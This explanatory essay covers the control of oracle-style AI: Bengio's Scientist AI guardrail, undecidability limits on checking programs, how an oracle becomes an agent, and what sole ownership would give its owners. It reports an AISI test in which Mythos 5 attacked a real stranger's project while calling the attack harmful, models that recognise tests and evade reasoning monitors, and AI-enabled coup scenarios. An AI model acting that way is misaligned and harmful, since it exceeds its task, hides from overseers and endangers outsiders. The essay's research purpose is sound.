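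In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin suggested to Bengio that adding an equally capable Scientist AI as a monitor would roughly double an existing system's computing cost, and Bengio agreed. The system might outwit a cheaper monitor, though Bengio thinks a guardrail needs less computing power because it only has to predict harm. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hoped for hundreds of millions from governments.

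Adapting an existing chatbot would be much cheaper and faster than training Scientist AI from scratch, but it would lose the mathematical guarantee. The theorem assumes that training starts from random weights, among which dangerous patterns are supposedly rare. A chatbot already has whatever goals its earlier training gave it, so the argument doesn't apply. Bengio still expects the adapted version to be more honest and wants to show this by experiment.

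Bengio also expects Scientist AI to match or exceed current models in ability, because it has to reason in explicit steps that fit together. Wiblin doubted this, arguing that if it were true, companies would already be investing in it. Bengio answered that companies were preoccupied with short-term competition and that he had not yet published the mathematics. He has since published it, so of his two explanations, only short-term competition still applies.

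Critics cited by Wiblin argue that the design would be less solid in practice than in theory, and that it may arrive too late to matter because the most advanced systems are improving so fast. LawZero's timetable supports the second point. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. A guardrail is also far from an oracle superintelligence, which has to be the most capable system its owners have, because a guardrail could be useful while knowing much less than the systems it monitors.

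### Experiments so far

No published experiment appears to have tested the theorem's main assumptions. LawZero's *Research* page describes a related study, completed before the safety paper, in which Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal signals of language models while they processed a particular sentence. The models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could identify which sentence had been disturbed, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances was dropout, which developers use during training, so a model might be able to tell training from ordinary use. That matters for any method that infers a system's behavior in use from its behavior in training, but the study does not show whether dangerous predictors are rare.

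Bengio and colleagues propose more direct tests. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among networks with nearly equal scores. Finding many would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it, because the search might have missed them. Researchers could also ask the same question in factual form and in "someone claimed" form, or paraphrase and translate it, and check whether the answers stay consistent.

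LawZero plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to adapt larger models step by step and measure whether deception declines. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this second comparison had already run into difficulty, since most freely available models score worse on standard tests after any further training, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A lower score would therefore not show that making a model more honest had made it less capable.

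### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem covers only the danger that the predictor itself ends up working towards harm. It does not cover isolated accidental errors, attackers who craft misleading questions, interactions between several predictors, or agents that people build around a predictor. It also takes *H* as given, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that specifying harm well is itself a very difficult question.

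The most important exclusion is deliberate misuse by people who have an honest predictor. The owners define harm, set the threshold and control the code that enforces both, so they could weaken or remove the guardrail. The paper gives the concentration of economic or political resources in a single actor as an example of a harmful event. An owner who hoped to become that actor would have no reason to enter that event as *H*, and the predictor would answer that owner's questions as accurately as anyone else's.

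If Scientist AI worked as intended, its owners would no longer need to fear that it was steering them and could act on its answers with more confidence, but nothing in the design would make them answerable to anyone else. Bengio considers this a significant gap. He told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an unintended loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent the latter.

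## Whether control over a superintelligence can be proved and kept

The safety theorem for Scientist AI covers only that design. Some computer scientists argue that no theorem could guarantee control of a superintelligence of any design, because of limits that apply to all programs.

### Why no procedure can detect every harmful program

The argument starts from the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will stop or run forever on a given input. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. Computer scientists call such a problem *undecidable*.

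Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this result to AI, and a journal published their paper in 2021. They considered a checker that would examine any program and report whether running it would harm people. Their proof that no such checker can exist goes as follows:

1. Suppose the checker exists. For any program and any input, it always finishes and always gives the right answer.
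2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. *T* runs in isolation, so it harms nobody by itself.
3. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program does harm if *T* stops. If *T* runs for ever, the program never reaches the harmful step.
5. Give the new program to the checker. Its verdict on harm also reveals whether *T* stops on *I*.
6. This works for every *T* and *I*, so the checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

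To extend the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program and take at least one harmful action. An oracle can only print answers, but printing Armstrong and O'Rourke's message *e*, which leads its readers to release the oracle, would count as a harmful action. Replacing "harm" with some other description of a program's behaviour would not help, because of Rice's theorem, a more general result from 1953. For example, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the letter *q*.

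### What a cautious checker can do

The proof is correct, but it only rules out a checker that approves every harmless program and rejects every harmful one. Owners could use one that approves a program if it finds a proof of safety within a week and rejects everything else. This checker always finishes, and it never approves a harmful program as long as its proofs rest on true assumptions. It will reject many harmless programs, and the theorem shows that some such mistakes are unavoidable. That matters little to owners who need one useful oracle rather than a way to judge every possible program.

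Owners can also design a system to be easy to check. For example, if a program sends all its output through a filter that deletes every *q*, a short proof shows that it never prints a *q*, whatever happens before the filter, even if a superintelligence produces the text.

One of the paper's own examples now supports this reply. A *busy beaver* is a program that writes the most symbols before stopping, of all programs its size. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that nobody had managed to prove that about 40 very simple programs, with only five internal states each, run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a machine-checked proof. The champion was a program from 1989 that stops after 47,176,870 steps. The general problem is still undecidable, but people solved this part of it. But the difficulty grows very quickly with size. A six-state program that the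 paper mentions runs for more than 10^36,534 steps, and a superintelligence would be vastly larger than any of these programs.

An oracle can avoid the halting problem. The instructions Bostrom sketched in 2005 limited it to five seconds and ten pages. A program with a five-second timer always stops, so its owners can run it in isolation and see exactly what it prints. They can't prove that reading the output will harm nobody, because that depends on how people behave, and no one has written a formal definition of harm that covers this. Alfonseca and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming, as a best case, that someone has already written perfectly reliable safety rules in a programming language.

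They anticipate the reply that programs can be formally verified. They answer that this works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, whereas a system meant to help with epidemics or poverty must take in the state of the world. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to prove that an oracle's advice is harmless, but a weaker one to someone who wants to prove facts about the channel that carries the advice. The owners of a low-bandwidth oracle could prove that it only ever prints one of 32 approved answers, though they would still have to judge those answers themselves.

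The paper also concedes that people sensibly rely on billions of ordinary programs that run without any guarantee, but it doubts that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. This doubt seems reasonable, because a system with preferences of its own might search for the fault that would do the most damage, unlike a faulty phone.

### Whether lesser minds can control greater ones

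The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more generally that people could not control a system much more intelligent than they are. In *Unpredictability of AI*, he reasons that anyone who could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the system. This contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

Control does not always require predicting exactly what a system will do. A chess player who cannot foresee a strong program's moves can still predict that it will win. Likewise, an oracle's owners need to know that its next answer will be true, but they would have no reason to ask if they already knew the answer. In mathematics, they can rely on a proof checker to reject an invalid proof, even of a theorem that nobody expected. Yampolskiy's argument is more worrying where the owners can neither predict an answer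 nor check it.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020), also by Yampolskiy, points out that a machine ordered to disobey can't comply, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. An oracle faces a similar problem with the question "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", since neither "yes" nor "no" would be true. This paradox shows that perfect obedience is logically impossible, but owners lose nothing by not giving such orders, and an oracle can avoid the problem if it is allowed to answer "undetermined".

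The same paper has a better example, in which a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under the most literal form of control, the car stops at once in the middle of the motorway. A more sensible car would wait for a safe place to pull over, and a more perceptive one would guess that the passenger needed a toilet and drive to the next rest stop. At the other extreme, the car stops at a gym without being told to, because it judges that the passenger needs exercise. Literal obedience is dangerous, but each improvement in the car's judgement leaves the passenger with less control. An oracle's owners face a milder version of this trade-off, since they can read a foolishly literal answer and ignore it, whereas the passenger is in danger as soon as the car stops.

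### Five requirements for control

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from the nature of superintelligence, not from any particular owner. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he writes that companies and nations in the AI race each expect to be the best holder of the resulting power, but that no human institution could reliably control it. His essay *Control Inversion* (2025) lists five requirements for control: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. The essay's subtitle refers to "superintelligent AI agents", which leaves open whether an oracle would meet each requirement more easily.

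*Comprehensibility* means that people can understand what the system is doing and why. An oracle's owners can spend a year studying an answer before acting on it, whereas they could never keep up with an agent that takes a thousand actions an hour. But the extra time only helps if people are able to understand the answer. An oracle's reasoning could be just as obscure as an agent's, and any explanation it gave would be another answer to check.

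An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to resist *goal modification*, because a version of itself with a different goal would be less likely to achieve the current one. An oracle whose reward for each question is settled before the next one arrives lacks this reason. If it acquired lasting preferences anyway, it could defend them only through its answers, for instance by recommending against retraining. That is an advantage over an agent, which might be able to copy itself elsewhere.

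An oracle does best on *behavioural boundaries*. An agent that books travel, writes software and moves money needs separate limits for each activity, and whether an action crosses a limit often depends on the circumstances. An oracle has one kind of output, and its owners can enforce the limit on that output with a simple filter or a short list. However, this limit has no effect on what people do after they read the answer.

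*Decision override* takes almost no extra work with an oracle, because nothing happens until somebody acts on the answer. A minister who distrusts a recommendation can simply not follow it. To override an agent, the minister would have to recognize a bad decision before the agent carried it out. But the power to refuse is only useful to someone who can tell which answers to refuse. If the oracle is right 99 times in 100 and the minister's doubts are no better than guesses, refusing will nearly always mean rejecting good advice.

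The last requirement, *emergency shutdown*, looks equally easy technically, because an oracle does nothing between questions and can't leave a task half finished. The difficulty is that people have arranged their work around its answers.

### A switch that nobody can afford to use

Suppose an electricity operator asks an oracle every five minutes which power stations to run. The answers are excellent, and over ten years the engineers who used to work this out by hand retire. The operator can still switch the oracle off in a second, but the country would then have blackouts for months while new engineers learned the job.

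Say the blackouts would cost $50 billion, and some engineers suspect that the oracle is steering the country towards a disaster that would cost $1,000 billion. If switching it off would prevent the whole disaster, doing so is worthwhile on average only when

*q* > *C*/*L*

where *q* is the chance that the suspicion is right, *C* the cost of shutdown and *L* the loss from the disaster. Here the threshold is 5%. In the first year, when the old staff could have taken over for $1 billion, it was 0.1%. The operator therefore needs fifty times as much evidence as before to justify using the same switch, and the oracle has done nothing to resist.

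Owners can keep *C* low by retaining trained staff, keeping an older and simpler system ready, and working without the oracle for one day each month. Hospitals test their emergency generators for the same reason. The monthly drills would also show owners how much they depend on the oracle before they have to do without it. The drills cost money and seem pointless while the oracle works, so a company with less cautious competitors would be tempted to stop them.

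An operator who follows every answer within five minutes also gives up most of the advantages of an oracle in the other four areas. Nobody has time to understand or reject an answer, so replacing the operator with a script would make little difference.

### How a series of questions becomes an agent

Turning an oracle into an agent takes very little software. The script does the following:

1. The owners state a goal, *G*.
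2. The script lists the actions that are available.
3. For each action *a*, it asks the oracle how likely *G* is if somebody takes that action.
4. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
5. It records what happened and starts again from step 2.

The script always chooses the action *a* with the largest *Q*(*G* | *a*, *h*), where *h* is the record so far and *Q* is the oracle's answer. The oracle only answers factual questions and may have no preference between their outcomes, but the oracle and script together are still an agent because they choose actions to reach the goal *G*.

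Automating this can save a lot of time. A water company with five valves, each with ten settings, has 100,000 possible combinations. If each question takes a thousandth of a second, the script finds the best combination in under two minutes. An employee who spent ten seconds reading each answer would need more than eleven days of nonstop work, and demand for water would have changed by then.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made a general case against proposals that developers build only tools that advise people. Branwen argues that agents have an economic advantage, since a person who has to approve every step makes a system slower and more expensive. Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time will learn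 more than one that waits for people to supply everything. The second argument is more troubling for a cautious owner, because the quality of an oracle's answers would fall behind that of rival systems even if its owner accepted slow decisions.

Google has already made the economic choice on a small scale. According to a 2018 post by its AI laboratory DeepMind, Google first used AI to recommend cooling settings to data centre staff. The staff said the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, so Google let the system adjust the cooling directly, under supervision. The decision was sensible and the system was nowhere near a superintelligence, but the case shows that owners can lose interest in a purely advisory system simply because following its advice is tedious.

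The pressure to automate depends on how quickly a decision must be made. A trading firm or a team defending a computer network may lose everything in the seconds that human approval takes. A parliament considering a new pension system will debate it for months anyway, so reading the oracle's answer carefully adds almost no delay. Laws that require human approval would therefore be easiest to keep for slow decisions, which include many of the most important ones.

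Approval also has to involve some thought. An official who signs off 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. The organisation could truthfully report that a person had approved every action, but the system would work almost exactly as it would without the official.

### Whether the conversion can preserve safety

Bengio thinks a script can turn an honest predictor into an agent without making it dangerous. The script would check every action with a guardrail like Scientist AI's and choose the best of those that passed. If that worked, owners could have an agent's speed and keep much of an oracle's safety.

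This proposal is attractive because it puts the goal and the limits in a short script that people can read, whereas an ordinary agent's goals are set somewhere in its training. But his safety theorem doesn't cover agents built around the predictor, and searching over many actions adds new requirements for the predictor's accuracy.

Suppose the water company's oracle makes excellent estimates except for one combination of valves in 10,000, whose chance of success it badly exaggerates. That would be an outstanding record for an adviser who answered a few questions a day. But among 100,000 combinations there are about ten such errors, and the script picks the combination with the highest estimate, which will probably be one of them. The estimates of harm have the same problem. If 1,000 of the combinations are harmful and the oracle wrongly passes one in a thousand of them, one harmful combination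 gets through, and the script will choose it if it also scores best on the goal.

In *Quantilizers* (2016), AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a partial remedy, which is to choose at random among the better actions instead of always taking the top one. If the script picked from the best tenth of the combinations, it would choose among 10,000 and have about a 0.1% chance of picking one of the ten errors. The average result would be somewhat worse, which owners in a close race might not accept. The method also assumes that most actions on the list are harmless, which is likely for valve settings but much less likely for military strategies.

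Even without errors, the script pursues whatever goal the owners give it. Any gaps in their description of that goal become dangerous again, because the script turns thousands of predictions into the solution of a problem. Bengio's method would catch a harmful way of reaching the goal if the owners had defined the harm. So the conversion can probably preserve the predictor's honesty, but it would lose an oracle's main protection, which is that a person has to decide to act.

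### A model that called an attack harmful and attacked anyway

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, show how far a model's answers can differ from its actions. In July 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm.

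The model had described the stranger as a character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that mistake explained the attack. They replayed the situation in a simulation with no internet access and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. At each level of evidence, they let the model continue its task and, separately, asked it about the consequences.

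With about four additions, the model's output described an attack as harmful and outside its task more than half the time. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced attacks to three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, which is far too high for a prohibition on harming strangers.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that real people would suffer. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models.

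The model's reasoning was also biased toward concluding that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that appeared when they asked whether the target was real, and all of them supported that conclusion. For example, the model sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although 2026 was the actual year. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. They had no access to the details of that training, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

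These models are agents, none of them is a superintelligence, and every test involved cybersecurity, so the results are only indirect evidence about oracles. The results do undermine one simple plan for converting an oracle into an agent, which is to question it thoroughly about harm and, if its answers are correct, conclude that it will respect them when it acts. Mythos 5 would often have answered such questions correctly.

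The results are more encouraging for Bengio's version, in which the oracle answers a separate question about harm before every action and the script follows the answer. Mythos 5's separate answers were often right when its actions were wrong, so a script that followed those answers would have stopped many of the attacks. However, the owners would need to ask a copy that was not working on the task, because as the model worked, it said more and more often that the target was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this.

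Reading the model's reasoning is a less reliable safeguard than asking separately. Järviniemi and colleagues recount that Anthropic investigated a similar incident of its own and concluded that its monitor would probably have missed it, because the model's reasoning made the action look legitimate. An oracle with the same bias could give its owners honest-looking reasons for the conclusion they wanted to hear.

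### Systems that recognize a test

In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, which tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, a more recent model, never did.

The newer models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The improvement could therefore mean that the newer models are better behaved or that they are better at noticing when they are being tested, and the researchers could not tell how much each contributed. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, but it still tried to deliver an attack in 32% of runs.

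The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report published in November, found more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An earlier revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioned that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

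Signs that a model is aware of being tested do not prove that it is behaving well to deceive its testers, since it may also behave well when it isn't being tested. Models also sometimes mistake real use for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model appeared to think it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's real internal use. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says that nothing around it is real, because Mythos 5 said that a real person was not real.

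An oracle's awareness of testing weakens any safety record built on special test questions, however many clean checks the record contains. Even so, an oracle should be easier to test fairly than an agent. An agent's actions take effect at once, so its testers must either build an artificial environment, which a capable model may recognize, or let it act in the real world, as AISI did by leaving the internet connected. An oracle's answer has no effect until someone reads it, so its owners can run their random checks on real questions with real data. The oracle would still recognize questions that its owners would never leave to chance, such as whether to go to war. The advantage also lasts only while a person reads each answer before anything acts on it, so owners who connect the oracle to a script also lose their best way of testing it.

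## What sole ownership of an oracle would give its owners

If an oracle answers truthfully and does as its owners ask, and nobody else has anything like it, its owners have a supply of correct answers that no rival can match. How much power this gives them depends on what they can do with those answers.

At the extreme, the owners might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let them dominate all rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes Bostrom's original definition, which sets the threshold at "complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that such an advantage is relative, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction. If an oracle gave its owners the recipe for an incurable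 plague, they could threaten everybody, but they could not use it to collect taxes or run a court.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual argument that advanced AI would provide such a lead, though they doubt its conclusion. In this argument, AI systems would take over most labour, large groups of them would speed up economic growth and technological progress, and the resulting advantage would lead to military superiority. The argument applies poorly to an oracle, because an oracle only does the thinking. It can design a factory, but somebody else has to fund, build and staff it.

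In the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), participants considered a team with a budget of $1 billion. Christiano pointed out that even if the team became 10,000 times as productive, it would account for only a modest fraction of world output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. Another participant, diegocaleiro, objected that a team doesn't have to outproduce the world to dominate it, because controlling a well-chosen part, such as the main armies, might be enough. This is a good objection, but owners with an oracle and little else would have to look for a part they could gain control of mostly by using the oracle's answers.

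### Turning forecasts into money

Finance is the field in which the owners would need the least beyond the oracle's answers. With a correct forecast of tomorrow's prices, anyone who has some capital and someone to trade with can make money by tomorrow.

An invented example shows how fast the capital could grow. The owners make one bet on each of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Every bet is at even odds, so they either win an amount equal to their stake or lose the stake. They size each bet by the *Kelly rule*, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. If *p* is the chance of winning, the rule is to stake the fraction

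*f* = 2*p* − 1

of current wealth. Owners who win exactly the expected share of their 250 bets multiply their wealth by

[(1 + *f*)^*p* × (1 − *f*)^(1 − *p*)]^250

| Chance of winning each bet | Share of wealth staked | Wealth after 250 bets | Chance of ending the year poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 1.05 times | about 45% |
| 55% | 10% | 3.5 times | about 22% |
| 60% | 20% | about 150 times | about 5% |

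The owner could profit from trading on the oracle's predictions even if many of them were wrong. Many price movements depend on events that can't be predicted from the oracle's data, so even a superintelligence might be right only 55% or 60% of the time on a typical day. But gains compound, so an owner who would have a very good year at 55% accuracy would earn far more at 60%.

The example becomes unrealistic over longer periods. Owners who started with $1 million and won 60% of their bets would have about $150 million after one year, $24 billion after two and $3.6 trillion after three. To follow the rule, they would then have to stake more than $700 billion in a day, and somebody would have to take the other side. If the market limited each bet to $1 million, the same accuracy would increase their wealth linearly, by an average of $200,000 a day, or $50 million a year.

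Real markets are thin enough that buying moves the price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a merger goes ahead, and trades at 50 cents. The oracle puts the chance at 60%, so each contract the owners buy at 50 cents earns them 10 cents on average. As they keep buying, the price rises, and at 60 cents further purchases earn nothing on average. Other traders notice the rise, guess that somebody knows something, and buy as well. Anyone can then infer the oracle's estimate, roughly, from the price.

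Counterparties also learn from their losses. A bank that has lost 150 of its 250 trades with the same fund will offer that fund worse terms. Once the bank knows that the fund owns an oracle, it has a reason not to sell whenever the fund wants to buy. The owners could reduce this problem by trading under many names and keeping to the largest markets, such as currencies and government bonds. They would probably still become very rich, but not come close to owning the world economy.

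The owners might not keep the money, either. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to begin taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. Trading profits are especially exposed because they are held in accounts that a government can freeze quickly.

An oracle could probably earn its owners more by telling them what to make than by telling them what to trade. A cheaper way to produce fertiliser, for example, would create new wealth instead of taking it from other traders, and customers would have no reason to avoid the seller. But the owners would need to get permits and build factories, which would take several years.

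### Discoveries and weapons

The delay between an answer and its use is even longer for most weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

Participants in the 2014 discussion argued about whether the United States could have used its first atomic bombs to dominate the world. One thought it could have, and another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace made a point that matters more for an oracle's owners: even if the country could have done it, a small group involved in the project would have found it very hard. The physicists knew how to make a bomb, but the government had the plants and the bombers.

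Today, world domination would also require overcoming other countries' nuclear weapons. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI might do this, either by finding and destroying a rival's submarines and mobile launchers or by making possible a missile defence that stops every missile.

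An oracle could help its owners find submarines if they fed it fresh data from enough sensors. They would still need the sensors, weapons and crews, and an attack would have to succeed almost perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has ten submarines at sea and that an attack has a 95% chance of sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one survives to retaliate. Even at 99% per submarine, that chance is nearly 10%. A truthful oracle would report these odds, and most owners would then decide against the attack.

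The rival would respond in the meantime. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such approaches and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A rival might also strike first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that merely pursuing a "strategic monopoly" on power could tempt other states to take preventive action while they still can. The owners could hardly build a national missile defence in secret, even though they could hide the oracle itself in an ordinary building.

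Software is the main exception. A list of unknown flaws in the programs that run a power grid is close to being a weapon, and a few people with laptops could use it. Defenders would normally use their own AI to find and repair the flaws, as Ajeya Cotra describes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). If only one group had an oracle, the defenders' AI would be much weaker. The attackers could then shut down a great deal, though cutting off a country's electricity would not be enough to let them govern it.

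### What rivals intend

Owners might also use an oracle to predict what other people would do or accept. For example, suppose a government wants to lease a port from a neighbour. It would pay up to $10 billion, the neighbour would accept $4 billion, and ordinary haggling would end at around $7 billion. If the government learns the neighbour's limit from an oracle, it can offer $4.1 billion and wait, saving almost $3 billion without threatening anybody. Over hundreds of deals, this advantage could be worth more than most weapons.

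The advantage shrinks once the neighbour finds out about the oracle. The neighbour's parliament could pass a law against leasing the port for less than $7 billion, which would change the limit the oracle had reported. Other intentions are unpredictable from the start. A president may not have decided yet, and if a general picks the date of an attack by rolling dice, the oracle can only give odds. An oracle also needs data, and some plans leave no trace in any data its owners can get.

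Knowing the odds of winning a war would also be valuable, but sole ownership would reduce the benefit. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities are hard to count or measure, so two states might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. An oracle could correct that mistake for its owners. They could share its prediction with the other side, but the other side would have little reason to trust either the prediction or their report of it.

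### Persuasion and allies

It is not settled whether persuasion alone could provide a decisive advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this among its open research questions, with persuasion as a possible non-violent alternative to physical attack, cyberattack or economic dominance.

An oracle could draft a different speech for every district and predict how voters there would respond. Its owners would still need a candidate, ways to reach voters, and an audience willing to listen while opponents argued back. In a close election, a swing of two percentage points would be enough to win. Winning would give the owners influence over one government until the next election, which is valuable but far short of world domination.

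A few well-placed people may be better targets than millions of voters. One participant in the 2014 discussion cited the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men defeated empires of millions, as an example of a decisive advantage. Others answered that imported diseases had caused much of the defeat and that large numbers of local rebels had joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied several years later that an advanced AI would have similar help. It might advise one side on strategy in a war between human factions and end up in charge.

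The owners of an oracle could gain the support of an armed faction by offering it better advice than its enemies had. This is probably the most plausible way for them to use the oracle's answers to gain armed force without building an army. It depends on finding people who already have soldiers and a reason to fight, and those people could turn on the owners or seize the oracle as soon as they had won.

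An oracle's answers are most useful to an owner who already has the other resources needed to act on them. A great power has an army, for example, while a hedge fund would have to find a way to acquire one.

### Seizing a country from within

A small group could also try to take over a state that already has an army. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, identifies three risk factors:

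- *Singular loyalty*: leaders replace soldiers or officials with AI systems that obey one person or a small group.
- *Secret loyalty*: AI systems appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else, and may pass the hidden loyalty on to the systems they help to design.
- *Exclusive access*: a few people have far better AI than everyone else for designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers.

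A pure oracle can directly give its owners only exclusive access to its capabilities. Forethought observes that AI systems with singular or secret loyalties lead to a coup when institutions such as the government and the army have put them to work, and an oracle commands no troops and fills no posts. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* notes that holding power has historically required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could stall. AI labour would remove that check, but an oracle's owners would still need people to carry out their plans.

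The check is weaker than it sounds. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could stop other forces from intervening. An officer planning a coup has to find out which other officers would join, and anyone asked might report the plan. An oracle with enough information about the officers could list those who would join.

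The oracle could also help its owners create the other two risk factors in machines that do act. Forethought gives the example of a company head who uses exclusive access to powerful AI to plant secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. With an oracle, the company head would ask how to plant them and have engineers follow the instructions, perhaps without knowing their purpose. A head of state could ask how to persuade an army to accept robots that put presidential orders first.

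If an army had already replaced many of its soldiers with robots, the owners might not need loyal soldiers. They could ask the oracle for flaws in the robots' software, and Forethought suggests that many military systems might share the same flaws if AI from a single project had designed most of them. A list of software flaws would then give the owners control of troops as well as power stations. An oracle therefore becomes more dangerous as the institutions around it automate, even if the oracle never changes.

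In another of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses and have it tell everyone that a coup already has broad support. A truthful oracle could not say this if it were false, but its owners could still show each officer only the true answers that made joining look wise.

Some leaders could gain power without a coup by winning elections, finding loopholes in the constitution and removing the limits on their power step by step, which political scientists call backsliding. An oracle comes closest to being sufficient for this route to power, because an elected leader already has a budget, a police force and a civil service, and mainly lacks good advice. Civil servants could still resist, but they would receive fewer obviously illegal orders under a step-by-step plan.

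In a LessWrong summary of their report (2025), Davidson and his co-authors suggest that the best way to take over the world might be to stage a coup in the country that leads in AI and continue from there. An oracle's owners could obtain factories and soldiers this way, which the oracle's answers do not provide. Nobody has attempted an AI-enabled coup, and Forethought's scenarios assume AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. The scenarios are a good explanation of how such a coup might work, but they are not evidence of how often one would succeed.

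### How likely a few people are to end up in control

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers have solved the alignment problem, so AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is a 60% chance that both assumptions hold, the chance that they hold and so few people end up in control is about 14%.

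Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company make up about 8 of the 23 percentage points. nonplus keeps this figure low mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which could notice the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Routes that involve a head of government make up most of the total. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company.

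nonplus reached these numbers by mixing gut estimates with a simple model, and the inputs to the model were more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses can reveal that they contradict one another, but it doesn't add any observations. The post itself gives wide ranges.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with excellent records in forecasting AI earned them mostly on technical questions. In Kokotajlo's early forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, the technical predictions largely came true, but most of the political and geopolitical ones did not. The 23% is largely a political forecast, which is another reason not to treat it as clearly different from 10% or 40%.

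The ranking of the routes is more believable than the total, because it follows from who already has money, factories and soldiers. The estimate also covers superintelligent systems of every kind, including agents that could run a company's factories or control its robots. A company with only an oracle would need human employees to do this work, and any of them might talk to a journalist, so its share of the risk should be even lower.

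### Whether a monopoly would last

Sole ownership gives the owners an advantage only while it lasts, and some uses of an oracle take much longer than others. In three months, the owners could win many bets or advise one side through an election campaign, but they could not build a missile defence. The shorter their period of sole ownership, the more they would be limited to gaining money and influence.

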